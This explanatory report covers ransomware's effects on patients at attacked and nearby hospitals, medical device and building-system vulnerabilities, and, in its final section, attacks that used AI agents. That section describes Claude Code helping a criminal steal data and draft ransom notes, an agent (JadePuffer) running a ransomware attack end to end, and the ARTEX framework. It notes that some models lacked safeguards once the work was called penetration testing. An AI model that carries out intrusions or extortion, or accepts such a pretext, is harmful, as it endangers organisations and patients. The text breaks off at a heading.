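Patients who cannot go to an attacked hospital go elsewhere. On 1 May 2021, ransomware hit Scripps Health, whose four hospitals handled about a quarter of inpatient stays in the San Diego region. The disruption lasted four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) studied two nearby hospitals in another health system, whose computers worked normally throughout. *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) examined cardiac arrests at the same two hospitals.

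| Two neighbouring hospitals, four weeks each | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 6,114 | 7,039 | 6,704 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment space (minutes) | 21 | 31 | 23 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Cardiac arrests outside hospital | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Of those, survived with good brain function | 4 | 1 | 5 |

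Ambulance arrivals rose by 35%. The share of patients who left before a clinician saw them rose from 2.6% to 5.1%. Patients admitted to the hospital typically spent nearly 14 hours in the emergency department, up from about 10.

Stroke care was less affected. The number of confirmed strokes more than doubled, but the median time to a CT scan was 18 minutes, compared with 19 before, and patients did not wait longer for clot-dissolving treatment. The hospitals seem to have protected stroke patients from delays while other patients waited longer.

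Dameff and colleagues had no comparison group, so a seasonal change could explain part of the increase. They also had no data from the region's two other large health systems. But the increase coincided with the attack, and other evidence supports the link. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) studied disruptive attacks across California from 2014 to 2020. Emergency visits and admissions at the attacked hospitals fell by more than 8% in the first week and more than 16% in the second, while emergency visits rose at nearby hospitals, Healthcare Dive reported. The attacked hospitals took up to eight weeks to return to normal, according to HealthDay's *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware* (2024). This is longer than in the Medicare study, perhaps because Abouk and Powell left out attacks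 that caused little disruption.

The most alarming result from San Diego is that survival with good brain function after cardiac arrest outside hospital fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack, then returned to about 40% afterwards. Crowding could explain the fall, because the number of intensive care patients at the two hospitals rose from about 67 to 77 a day. Longer ambulance journeys could also explain it, but Pham and colleagues did not have complete records of transport times.

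These percentages are based on very few patients. The 40% is four out of ten, and the 4.5% is one out of 22. If two fewer patients had done well in April, the starting rate would have been 20%. The researchers also lacked complete information on how long each patient's heart had stopped and whether a bystander gave CPR, both of which strongly affect survival. Across all cardiac arrests, in and out of hospital, the share with a heart rhythm that responds to an electric shock fell from 33% to 21% during the attack. That difference was not statistically significant, but patients with such rhythms are much more likely to survive, so the hospitals may have received sicker patients during the attack. The attack probably made outcomes worse, but the fall from 40% to 4.5% is too uncertain to treat as its typical effect.

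The larger Medicare study found no increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals, which is consistent with the San Diego result because the two studies mostly cover different patients. The published Medicare analysis follows patients already admitted to the neighbouring hospitals. Staff had examined them and begun treatment, so a crowded emergency department endangered them less than someone arriving by ambulance. In San Diego, ten of the 22 people who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital never regained a heartbeat, and patients like them often die before being admitted.

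McGlave and colleagues also checked patients admitted to neighbouring hospitals during the first week of an attack and again found no increase in the death rate, but cardiac arrests are too rare to change that rate much. Four of the 22 San Diego cardiac arrest patients survived to leave hospital, compared with about nine if April's survival rate had held. Five extra deaths among the two hospitals' 1,722 emergency admissions that month would raise the death rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

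The Medicare study could have missed an increase of that size. Neprash and colleagues estimated an increase of 0.13 points across all hospitals in the same regional market, but the margin of error extends to about 0.4. For the hospitals nearest the attacked one, it extends to about 0.9. The evidence therefore rules out a large average increase across a region, but not serious harm to a few patients at a neighbouring hospital. The San Diego attack was also unusually severe because it disrupted so much of the region's capacity at once.

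Attacks affect many more hospitals than they hit directly. About 4% of American hospitals had a ransomware attack between 2016 and 2021, but McGlave and colleagues estimate that the attacks affected one in four hospital markets.

### Rural patients

Neighbouring hospitals can only help if patients can reach them. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024) uses the same attack database and Medicare claims. In the first week of an attack, admissions fell by similar amounts at rural and urban hospitals (15% and 17%). But the nearest hospital not under attack was four to seven times farther away for rural hospitals, in both distance and travel time. The median journey took more than 30 minutes for rural patients and less than 10 for urban patients, according to the University of Minnesota.

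Emergency visits fell by 10% at rural hospitals, compared with 19% at urban ones. One likely reason is that rural patients had nowhere else to go and kept coming to hospitals that were working without their usual systems. Outpatient visits fell more at rural hospitals, by 35% compared with 22% at urban ones.

The study did not measure whether the extra distance killed anyone. It very plausibly could have, since half an hour matters a great deal to someone with a stroke or major bleeding. But rural hospitals are small and attacks on them are few, so a study of deaths could easily miss even a substantial effect.

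### What the 316 reported harms show

Death rates don't measure most of what happens to patients during an attack. In September 2026, Isabel Straw and colleagues published a systematic review that is the broadest attempt to list the other effects. They found 59 studies of cyberattacks that affected patient care, covering 13 countries. They then searched 3,408 health-related forums on Reddit for posts that mentioned attacks by name or type. Clinicians on the team checked 779 posts and kept 184.

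The review counts 316 harms, 132 from the studies and 184 from Reddit. The researchers have published them all as an open dataset called CIPHER, which links technical failures to their effects on patients. The count includes both injuries to patients and disruptions that the clinicians judged to be a risk to patients, such as late blood tests across a whole hospital. The 316 harms show the range of things that go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often each one happens.

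The studies give numbers for a few types of harm. At one cancer service, outpatient visits fell by 41% immediately after an attack, and visits for chemotherapy and other infusions initially fell by 63%. The share of hip fracture patients who developed pressure sores in hospital rose from 2.1% before one attack to 3.1% afterwards. In New Zealand, the number of people waiting four months for planned surgery rose by 25%. The review also cites a report of 170 incidents of patient harm from the Synnovis attack in London, in addition to the one confirmed death.

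Many of the harms involved equipment and building systems, but the evidence for them varies a great deal.

| What failed | Reported effect on patients | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy | Interrupted courses of treatment | Published studies |
| Tracking of sterilised instruments | Cancelled surgery, because staff could not confirm that instruments were sterile | Published study of one French hospital |
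| Door access and paging | Staff could not reach patients or call for help, and some described deaths | Reddit posts |
| Call alarms on wards | Nurses gave patients bells and whistles | Reddit posts |
| Fetal monitoring | A baby was born without brain activity, according to one post | Reddit posts |
| Networked laboratory fridges | Treatments such as blood products became harder to get | Reddit posts |

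The radiotherapy evidence is the strongest because departments in several countries have described the same problem. The review's summary attributes the problem to compromised radiotherapy machines, but the Irish centres stopped treating patients because they had lost access to treatment plans and patient records.

The evidence on fetal monitors is much weaker. The review's summary refers to "fetal deaths due to telemetry failures", but its main example is an anonymous post about a monitor that picked up the mother's heart rate instead of the baby's. That error can occur without a cyberattack. An attack could make it more dangerous by preventing staff at a central station from seeing the display, which the mother in the Springhill lawsuit alleged had happened. According to the review, that case was settled, so it produced no court finding on the cause of death.

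The door failures deserve attention even though the evidence is limited. A locked door can delay a resuscitation team by a few minutes, and a patient can die in that time. Hospitals can easily check whether their doors open when the network is down.

### Which patients are most at risk

Straw and colleagues identify two groups of patients who are particularly exposed. The first is people who need urgent treatment, such as those with a stroke, cardiac arrest, severe infection or major injury, and who can die if it is delayed by minutes or hours. The evidence is stronger for this group than for the other because it includes the San Diego measurements.

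The other group depends on digital systems to stay well and can deteriorate quickly without them. It includes people with cancer or diabetes and people who rely on regular prescriptions. An attack may cut off a diabetic person's glucose sensor readings at home, leaving them dangerously ill, and also slow blood tests at the hospital where they seek treatment. Counts of emergency patients would include the harm from slower tests but not show that the attack had also caused the original illness.

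According to the review, the Medicare study by Neprash and colleagues found that, among patients already in hospital, deaths rose more for those in intensive care and those with several illnesses. This makes sense, because intensive care staff rely on computers to calculate doses and spot trends, and staff lose more information when they can't see the records of a patient with many illnesses. Allergies are a particular danger. One study in the review found that if staff missed an allergy at admission, they were unlikely to catch it later on the ward.

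In the working paper, McGlave and colleagues also found a larger effect among Black patients, whose death rate rose by about 2.2 percentage points. They connect this with other research showing that Black patients suffer more when hospitals are overstretched. The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimate predates the published version and covers a smaller group of patients. The finding is still a good reason for hospitals to check who waits longest during downtime.

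### What Reddit posts can and cannot show

Published studies most often described harms in emergency medicine, general surgery and cancer care, while the Reddit posts more often described harms in psychiatry, neurology, general medicine and obstetrics. People with migraine and chronic pain wrote that they could not get their usual medicines, and others lost access to online therapy. Hospital researchers could easily miss these harms because the patients were at home.

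Posts can also reveal problems that staff do not report officially. Some staff wrote that their employers had discouraged them from reporting problems linked to an attack, and that they feared losing their jobs. Even if nobody can confirm it, a post about a jammed door or a failed call alarm is useful to a hospital planning an exercise, because the hospital can test its own doors and alarms.

But a Reddit post can't establish that an attack caused a death. The researchers removed names, employers and locations to protect privacy, which makes the stories hard for others to check. The writer may have seen only part of what happened, and several posts may describe the same event. Posts also can't show how common a harm is, because nobody knows how many patients had no problem or had one and didn't write about it. Reddit's users tend to be younger than hospital patients, so the older people whom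 the Medicare study found at risk are probably underrepresented.

### What has not been measured

The figure of 69 to 76 deaths covers only people in traditional Medicare, so it excludes almost all children and women giving birth, most adults under 65, and older people in private Medicare plans. It also excludes people who died in an ambulance on the way to a more distant hospital. The true number of deaths in those six years was probably higher, but there is no sound way to estimate how much higher from Medicare data, because a newborn baby and an 80-year-old with heart failure depend on different equipment and face different risks.

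A more basic limit is that the study includes only 74 attacks on hospitals, despite covering millions of hospital stays. Patients at the same hospital during the same attack are not independent pieces of evidence, so adding more of them would not make the estimate much more precise. The data also end in 2021. Hospitals may since have become better at working without computers, or more dependent on them, and either change would alter the number of deaths per attack.

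Incident reports should fill some of these gaps, but attacks often disable the system that staff use to file them. A study of intensive care units in India, described in the review, found no systematic data on near misses or patient outcomes from when the computers were down. Dameff and colleagues add that hospitals worry about legal liability, which gives them a reason not to investigate too closely. A hospital could still collect reports during an attack by keeping paper incident forms on every ward and entering them once its systems return.

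Slow harms are the hardest to count. If an attack cancels a scan and a cancer goes unnoticed for six months, the patient may die years later in another hospital, and nobody will connect the death with the attack. One Reddit user wrote that doctors missed the return of a relative's lung cancer because a follow-up scan was cancelled. Neprash is now leading a study of safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor and uninsured patients, and rural hospitals (McDill, 2026, *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*).

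## Could an attacker hurt a patient through a medical device?

Security researchers have shown several times that an intruder could take control of an infusion pump, a heart implant or a patient monitor. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of an attacker using one to hurt a patient. This is partly because attackers face practical obstacles, but such an attack could also be hard to recognise.

### Hospira infusion pumps, 2015

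In 2014, Billy Rios, an independent security researcher, told the US government about flaws in a Hospira infusion pump that lets patients give themselves pain relief within set limits. The FDA warned hospitals in May 2015, after a researcher had made the flaws public.

According to the FDA, Hospira and an independent researcher confirmed on 31 July 2015 that someone could reach another Hospira pump, the Symbiq, through a hospital's network. An intruder could have changed the dose and given a patient too much or too little of a drug. The FDA urged hospitals to stop using the Symbiq. Hospira had already stopped making it for unrelated reasons, so the lasting remedy for hospitals was to buy different pumps.

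### St. Jude heart implants, 2016 to 2018

MedSec, a security company, found flaws in St. Jude Medical's pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, and in their home transmitters. It took the findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that was betting on a fall in St. Jude's share price, instead of going to St. Jude first. Muddy Waters published the findings in August 2016.

St. Jude denied the claims and sued. Researchers at the University of Michigan also doubted one of the demonstrations, because the errors it showed can appear when an implant is not connected properly. But in January 2017 the FDA confirmed flaws that could have let an intruder drain an implant's battery or make it give the wrong pacing or shocks.

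Abbott, which had just bought St. Jude, updated the home transmitters that month. It released an update for the pacemakers in August 2017 and another for the defibrillators in April 2018, about 20 months after the flaws became public. Patients had to visit a clinic for the implant updates, which carried a very small risk of causing a malfunction. Doctors had to weigh that risk against the risk of an attack that nobody had seen outside a laboratory.

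### URGENT/11, 2019

In July 2019 the security company Armis published 11 flaws, which it called URGENT/11, in a piece of networking software. AHA's *FDA alerts providers, others to medical device cyber vulnerability* explains that the software was part of several operating systems and could be in a wide range of medical and industrial devices. The FDA warned in October that an intruder could take over an affected device, change what it did or stop it working. By then, makers had found the software in an imaging system, an infusion pump and an anaesthesia machine.

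The developer of the main affected operating system had patches ready when Armis published its findings, but each device maker then had to work out which of its products contained the software and test a patch for each one, so fixes arrived at different times. In December 2020 Armis estimated that 97% of affected OT devices were still unpatched. Armis sells tools for finding such devices, and its estimate covers all industries, not just hospitals, but the long delay fits what is known about patching in health care.

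### Contec patient monitors, 2025

After an outside researcher reported a flaw in the Contec CMS8000, a Chinese-made bedside monitor, the US cybersecurity agency CISA tested three versions of the monitor's software. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) reports that the monitor tried to contact an internet address registered to a university and could accept and run software from there. It also sent patients' data to that address when it started up.

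CISA called this a backdoor, meaning a hidden way in, because a normal update system checks that new software is genuine and records its version. This one did neither, so a hospital could not know what its monitors were running. Contec sent CISA revised software in November and December 2024, but it still contained the function. CISA saw the monitors try to reach the university but never saw a connection succeed.

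Claroty bought a monitor, took it apart and disagreed that it contained a backdoor. *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* points out that Contec and its resellers print the address the monitor contacts in their manuals and tell hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring server. On this account, the monitor was looking for a server inside the hospital, and Contec had carelessly chosen an address that belonged to someone else on the public internet. Claroty could start the update only by pressing a button on the monitor as it switched on, and found no server offering software at that address.

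The manuals are strong evidence for Claroty's explanation, since a company hiding a way into its device would be unlikely to print it there. They do not explain why Contec left the function in after CISA had raised the problem, though Contec may have seen it as an ordinary update feature. Carelessness is the better explanation on the public evidence, but nobody can determine intent from software alone. In February 2025, CISA updated its advisory to include a flaw that Claroty had reported, and still classed that flaw as a hidden function.

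WLRN's *Florida's AG sues Chinese maker of patient monitors, alleging cybersecurity risks* (2025) reports that Florida's attorney general sued Contec and a Miami reseller in June 2025. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Issues Subpoenas to Companies Selling Medical Devices* (2025) alleges that Contec concealed serious security problems. Claroty's findings about the manuals count against part of that allegation.

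The dispute matters more for deciding whether to trust Contec's other products than for the monitors themselves, whose design is dangerous either way. Claroty had already shown at a 2022 conference that it could make a monitor display false vital signs or lock it completely. The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) warns that an intruder could attack every vulnerable monitor on a network at the same time.

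The FDA told hospitals to disconnect the Contec monitors from their networks and to stop using any that relied on remote monitoring. In July 2025, five months after the public warning, Contec released a patch that removes networking altogether. Nurses can then see the readings only at the bedside, so a ward that used a central monitoring station has to buy other monitors or put more staff at the beds.

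### What the FDA's statement covers

The FDA says it knows of no injuries or deaths associated with cybersecurity incidents in any of the cases on its list of device security alerts. It also says it knows of no device in clinical use that anyone has "purposely targeted". The list runs from 2013 to January 2025 and includes the Hospira, St. Jude, URGENT/11 and Contec flaws.

Later recalls have not produced a confirmed exception:

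- A recall over security flaws in the controllers of Impella heart pumps affected more than 100,000 devices. Nobody had tied an attack to the flaws, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces recall for Johnson & Johnson devices due to cybersecurity risk*.
- Edan began recalling patient monitors in October 2025 after the FDA wrote to it about possible security problems, recall data from the FDA (2026) show.
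- GE HealthCare recalled 24 CT scanners in March 2026 over a flaw in how a linked server checked logins, as Iversen (2026), in *GE HealthCare recalls 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability*, reports.
- A flaw in the imaging software IntelePACS could let an intruder change or delete patients' scans, according to Yesil (2026), in *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk*. Yesil does not mention an actual attack.

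The FDA's statement covers only the flaws on the list. An attack can also disable a device without targeting it, as happened with WannaCry. FDA's *2026 cybersecurity guidance* (2026) notes that cybersecurity incidents have put medical devices and hospital networks out of action.

Intruders have also reached computers that control devices. In 2018 the security company Symantec found a spying group's malware on computers that ran X-ray and MRI machines. The group seemed to want information and did not appear to interfere with the scans.

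The FDA's knowledge is also limited to what makers, hospitals and patients report. People report harm when a device fails visibly. In October 2026 the FDA issued an alert about Philips Lumify, a portable ultrasound system whose app could suddenly block scanning until the user registered the probe again online. Philips had reports of eight serious injuries and four deaths linked to the problem, according to Newsroom America's *FDA Early Alert* (2026). No attacker was involved. Some of the failures happened in ambulances and other places with no signal, where crews could not register the probe.

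An attack might be less visible. *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* compares an MRI machine that fails to start, which staff notice at once, with one whose images an intruder has altered. A doctor who treats a patient based on a false scan may never find out. An overdose from a pump could look like a nurse's mistake, and a device that keeps no proper log, like the Contec monitor, would leave investigators little to examine. The FDA's statement is therefore good evidence that attackers do not often harm patients through devices, but much weaker evidence that they never have.

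### Why a demonstration is not yet an attack

Researchers can test a device on a laboratory bench, with no patient attached and as much time as they need, but an attacker first has to reach a device that somebody is using. For some flaws, this is difficult. The FDA explained in 2022 that someone attacking one family of Medtronic insulin pumps would have to be near the patient while the pump was pairing with another component. A pump on an undivided hospital network is much easier to reach, because criminals regularly break into hospital networks.

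Hospitals cannot always use ordinary security measures to make such an attack harder. *Securing the Internet of Medical Things* gives the example of a password on an emergency ventilator, which could delay treatment if a nurse forgot it. Fingerprint recognition works badly with gloves, and face recognition works badly with masks.

An attacker who gets in also has to know what the device is doing. The same change in a pump's rate might do little if the pump holds an antibiotic and be fatal if it holds a strong opioid. A pump's network address will not normally show which drug the pump holds or how ill the patient is. Someone who wanted to hurt a particular person would need that information, and it would have to stay true long enough for them to act on it.

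A patient's safety also depends on alarms and staff, as a September 2026 alert about VOCSN ventilators shows. A loose cable could cause the ventilators to restart. The ventilator sounds an alarm when this happens, and the danger then depends on whether the patient can breathe unaided and how quickly someone provides another means of ventilation, according to Newsroom America's *FDA Issues Early Alert on React Health VOCSN Ventilator Reboot Risk* (2026). The maker had no reports of deaths or serious injuries. In intensive care a nurse may arrive within seconds, but a patient who uses the same ventilator at home may have only a relative to help.

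False readings are harder to catch than a stopped machine because they may not set off an alarm. The FDA told staff using Contec monitors to compare the numbers on the screen with the patient's actual condition. A nurse watching 20 patients from a central station cannot do this, because only someone at the bedside can see that a patient is blue and struggling to breathe.

Lack of motive is probably the main reason these attacks have not been common. Ransomware gangs want money, and they can extort a whole hospital by locking its servers, without knowing anything about pumps. Killing a patient through a pump would draw much more police attention without earning them more money, which may be why the Düsseldorf attackers handed over their decryption key. But these reasons would not deter a hostile state, an angry employee or someone who wants to kill a particular patient.

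Most of these obstacles apply only to precise attacks. An attacker who disables every monitor on a ward needs to know nothing about the patients, and no nurse can watch 20 beds at once. Disabling many devices would also suit a gang that wanted a ransom. Losing many devices together is therefore a more realistic danger than a secretly altered dose, and hospitals should practise for it first.

### Why a severity score does not measure clinical harm

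Security teams usually rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each one a score from 0 to 10. The base score combines how easy the flaw is to exploit with how much it affects the secrecy, accuracy and availability of a system, but it does not include harm to patients. The examples below use CVSS version 3.1 and assume flaws that are easy to exploit without a password.

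| What the flaw allows on an infusion pump | Basic score |
|---|---|
| Someone on the network can read all its data but change nothing | 7.5 (high) |
| Someone on the network can stop it but do nothing else | 7.5 (high) |
| Someone standing at the pump can take full control of it | 6.8 (medium) |

The CVSS formula rates a data leak and a stopped pump as equally serious. It ranks full control of the pump below both because the intruder has to be in the room. That lower ranking makes sense for a server in a locked room, but visitors walk past infusion pumps all day. The score is also the same for a pump in a cupboard and one keeping a patient's blood pressure up. Users can adjust a CVSS score for their own setting, but somebody who knows the ward has to do it for each device.

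FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) recommends that device makers judge how easily someone could exploit a flaw separately from how badly a patient could be hurt if they did. Separating these judgments is better, but the maker cannot know whether a given hospital has a spare device or enough nurses to notice a fault.

Counts of flaws have the same weakness, because they do not show how many could affect treatment. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan et al., 2025) cites research that found 993 vulnerabilities in 966 medical products. Methods for attacking 160 of the vulnerabilities were public, which makes those more urgent, but most of the 993 were in health IT applications. An FDA infographic reports that the agency and its partners identified 479 vulnerabilities over ten years, while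 the FDA issued 17 safety alerts, so most known flaws evidently did not seem dangerous enough for a public warning.

The best-known figure is that 53% of devices have a critical vulnerability. Mitra and colleagues attribute it to an FBI notice about connected medical devices and other internet-connected equipment in hospitals. The Siemens Healthineers announcement in Hodson changes this to 53% of "all hospital equipment", which would also include unconnected items such as ordinary beds and stethoscopes. "Critical" is a technical rating, and some of the equipment may be cameras or phones, so even the original figure does not mean that an attacker could hurt patients through half of a hospital's devices.

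### Ventilation, doors and lifts

The clearest public case of someone deliberately breaking into a hospital's operational technology happened in 2009, when Jesse McGraw, a night security guard at a Dallas clinic, broke into the computer that controlled the building's heating, ventilation and air conditioning. McGraw also broke into a nurses' station computer. Prosecutors said a change in temperature could have harmed vulnerable patients and spoiled drugs. The FBI arrested McGraw before any reported harm, and a court later handed down a prison sentence of just over nine years.

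McGraw led a hacking group and wanted the computers for an attack on a rival group, so harm to patients would have been a side effect. As a guard, he also had a legitimate reason to be in the building at night. Network segmentation does little against someone who can walk up to the machine.

In 2021 researchers at Armis also published nine flaws in a pneumatic tube system that carries blood samples and medicines within more than 3,000 hospitals. An intruder could have used them to stop deliveries or take over the system. Swisslog, the maker, released an update at the time that fixed eight of the nine.

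In 2022 the security company Cynerio found five flaws in Aethon's TUG robots, which carry medicines and linen, open doors and call lifts. An intruder could have used the robots to block corridors or lifts, or delayed medicines. Aethon fixed the flaws before Cynerio published them. The same year, Trellix researchers found that an intruder could unlock doors run by a widely used control panel that Carrier sold, and hide this from the people monitoring the doors. Carrier issued updates.

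Staff can work around many failures of building systems if they notice them. Porters can carry blood samples by hand, and fire rules usually require doors on escape routes to open when the power fails. Ventilation failures are harder to notice because a surgeon cannot feel whether air is flowing into or out of the theatre. If an intruder made the control computer show normal pressure, staff would need a separate gauge on the wall to spot the problem. A resulting infection might appear days later and look like any other.

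A stuck hospital lift can delay treatment by keeping an intensive care patient from an operating theatre several floors away. In an office, a stuck lift is an inconvenience, but the lift's software would get the same severity score in both buildings.

The lack of known harm is even less informative for building systems than for medical devices. The FDA does not regulate ordinary lift or door controllers, so its alerts and harm reports do not cover them. The accounts of deaths behind locked doors in Straw's review come from anonymous Reddit posts.

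### Did a quarter of organisations really have device attacks?

Surveys by RunSafe Security seem to contradict the FDA's statement. In a 2026 press release, RunSafe reported that 24% of health care organisations had experienced attacks affecting medical devices, up from 22% in 2025, and that 80% of the incidents caused moderate or significant disruption to patient care. RunSafe sells software that protects devices from attack, so it benefits if hospitals believe such attacks are common.

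The 2026 survey had 551 respondents in the United States, Britain and Germany. TechTarget's *Medical device security improves, but cyberattacks remain pervasive* reports that RunSafe recruited them through Pollfish, an online survey company, and that all were involved in buying medical devices. They were not a random sample of hospitals. Someone who buys scanners may know little about what security staff found on the network, and more than one respondent may work for the same organisation.

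RunSafe also used a broad definition of an attack, "cyberattacks or exploited vulnerabilities involving medical devices". That could include an intruder changing a pump's settings or a scanner becoming useless because ransomware had locked the image archive. 24x7 reports that malware infections and network intrusions were the most common types in the 2025 survey. Respondents described effects such as delayed diagnoses, longer stays and manual workarounds, which hospitals also experience when only their ordinary computers go down.

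One survey result from 2025 is hard to believe as reported. More than a third of the affected organisations said they had experienced ransomware "specifically designed to disrupt device operations". Since 22% of the 605 respondents were affected, that would be at least about 45 organisations, yet the FDA knew of no purposeful targeting in any of its listed cases. Dozens of such attacks could hardly have stayed hidden from every regulator and security company. Respondents probably chose that answer because ransomware had stopped their devices working, whether or not it was designed to.

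The surveys do not show that attacks are increasing either. HealthExec's *Race tightens between cybersecurity pros in healthcare and cyber bad guys everywhere* presents the change from 22% to 24% as a rise, but with samples of this size, the margin of error on the difference would be about five percentage points even if the samples were random. The rise in incidents affecting patient care, from 75% to 80%, has a margin of about ten points because it is based on roughly 130 affected respondents in each year.

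The 24% figure is best read as the share of device buyers who said a cyber incident had involved their organisation's devices in some way. That share is believable because hospitals often disconnect equipment during an attack. To find out how often intruders tamper with devices, researchers would have to survey security staff about what happened to each device and whether anyone examined it afterwards.

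## What have attackers done with AI so far?

Attackers have used AI agents to break into companies, universities and government bodies. In several cases the agents did most of the technical work, though people still set the goals. Nobody has publicly confirmed that an intrusion run by AI has disrupted patient care.

Most of the evidence comes from AI developers, security companies and US agencies, which rarely name the victims. This means outsiders can seldom check how much damage an attack did or how much of the attack a person directed.

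### An extortion campaign, 2025

In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care organisations, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. According to the report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), Claude Code searched for weak systems, helped the criminal break in and decided which data to copy. It also studied the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes.

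The criminal chose the campaign's purpose and directed Claude through it. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data but did not encrypt it, so the victims could keep using their computers. At a health care organisation, such an attack exposes patients' private information but does not stop a scanner or a laboratory.

Anthropic is a good source on what the model did, because it could see the criminal's exchanges with Claude, but a weaker one on what happened to each victim afterwards.

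### JadePuffer

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what seemed to be the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish. Sysdig called it JadePuffer. According to a summary by the consultancy Ankura, the agent broke into a server exposed to the internet, collected passwords and keys from it, and then took over a second server in live use. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. The flaws it used were already public, one since 2021.

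Sysdig recognised the agent partly because the malicious code contained a running commentary in ordinary language and failed logins were corrected within seconds. This is good evidence that a language model was writing and adapting the code. It is weaker evidence that nobody was supervising, because a person watching the agent work would leave no trace on the victim's server. Someone must also have set the agent up.

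The agent made two mistakes that an experienced gang would try to avoid. It never saved the encryption key or sent it to anyone, so not even the attacker could unlock the data. It also seems to have copied the Bitcoin address in the ransom note from public documentation, in which case a payment would not have reached the attacker.

Ankura's summary doesn't connect JadePuffer with health care. The attackers in the Ireland and Düsseldorf cases eventually handed over their decryption keys, but if the key is lost, as in the JadePuffer case, a hospital can only rebuild from backups.

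### Scripts for industrial controllers

In August 2026 several US agencies, including CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency, warned about attackers using AI mainly to write code. The attackers were interested in Siemens S7 programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run machinery such as pumps and valves. PC Gamer's *'This is not a theoretical risk—it is an active threat'* quotes the agencies as saying attackers had disguised AI-generated scripts as legitimate monitoring tools.

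The agencies described reconnaissance and preparation. The scripts read and wrote data on controllers, possibly to test what the attackers could do or to prepare for a later attack. The agencies also listed what such an attack might cause, including damaged equipment and interference with safety systems, but these were possible effects, not damage already done. They did not blame any country, but Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official who now works for the security company Halcyon, suspected a link to Iran.

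The agencies said AI had greatly reduced the time and expertise needed to write working attack tools for this equipment. If so, building systems may lose some of the protection that obscurity has given them. Few criminals know how to program an industrial controller, and until recently the rest would have had to learn or hire someone who did.

The agencies listed commercial facilities among the most targeted sectors, but not health care. Large hospitals use similar controllers for boilers, pumps and ventilation. The warning is a good reason for a hospital to find out which controllers it has, but it does not show that anyone has attacked hospital controllers.

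### ARTEX

ARTEX is software that coordinates several AI agents to break into networks. A user types a goal in ordinary language, and the agents look for weaknesses, get in and copy data with little further instruction. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike compared the AI model to a car's engine and tools like ARTEX to the rest of the car.

ARTEX's developer released the tool for free in July 2026, according to an FBI alert dated 13 November, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). The developer said it was meant for penetration tests, which are authorised mock attacks. Greig (2026) writes in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that after reports of abuse, the developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it.

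By then other people had made copies of ARTEX, and a commercial version also exists. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels that anyone could reach over the internet. Some of these may belong to legitimate testers, and other panels are hidden behind firewalls, so the count doesn't show how many attackers use ARTEX.

#### Who the attackers targeted

The FBI says attackers have used ARTEX against organisations in ten sectors, including health care, since at least August 2026. Its alert does not name a health care victim or describe an attack on one. Its main examples come from other industries. In South Korea, attackers stole the personal information of roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions. Another group broke into a cloud backup service run by ConnectWise, which makes IT management software, and gained access to more than 2,250 customer accounts.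 Greig reports that Microsoft attributed that attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state.

The ConnectWise attack is the more worrying example for hospitals. As with Synnovis, the attackers reached many organisations through one supplier, but this one provided backups, which a hospital needs to recover from ransomware. The FBI also warned that ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services and links to outside companies, and hospitals have many of these.

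#### How fast it works

Some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Privileged access is administrator-level control, which lets an intruder change settings and open other people's files.

The attackers in Ireland, by comparison, took eight weeks, and two organisations that acted on warning signs in the last few days kept their networks from being locked. Staff facing an attack at ARTEX's fastest pace would have had hours at most to respond, and might not have read a warning email in time.

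The three-hour figure describes only some of the intrusions, and the FBI gave no average. Privileged access is also only one step towards locking a hospital's systems. People can be fast too. In 2022 The DFIR Report, a group of security analysts, described a ransomware gang that went from first access to encryption in under four hours. ARTEX probably matters more for letting small groups attack many targets at once at this pace than for any gain in speed.

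Agents that work this quickly also set off many alerts. The FBI reported that security software had blocked some attempts to reach the servers that control logins, so ordinary defences can still stop some of these attacks. But many medical devices cannot run such software, and a hospital without night-time security staff may not see an alert until morning.

#### Which AI models attackers used

ARTEX has no AI model of its own, but users can connect it to models such as Claude, OpenAI's GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' systems that investigators examined, above all DeepSeek's Flash models. According to the FBI, this is because they are capable and fairly cheap, and showed no noticeable safeguards when attackers presented the work as penetration testing.

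DeepSeek usually releases its models with open weights, but the FBI did not say how many attackers ran downloaded copies. Some clearly used online services instead. Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models, and the groups then used the stolen accounts to pay for the computing they needed to steal more, according to Greig. A company can at least close a stolen account once it notices the abuse.

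### What the FBI means by "super intelligence"

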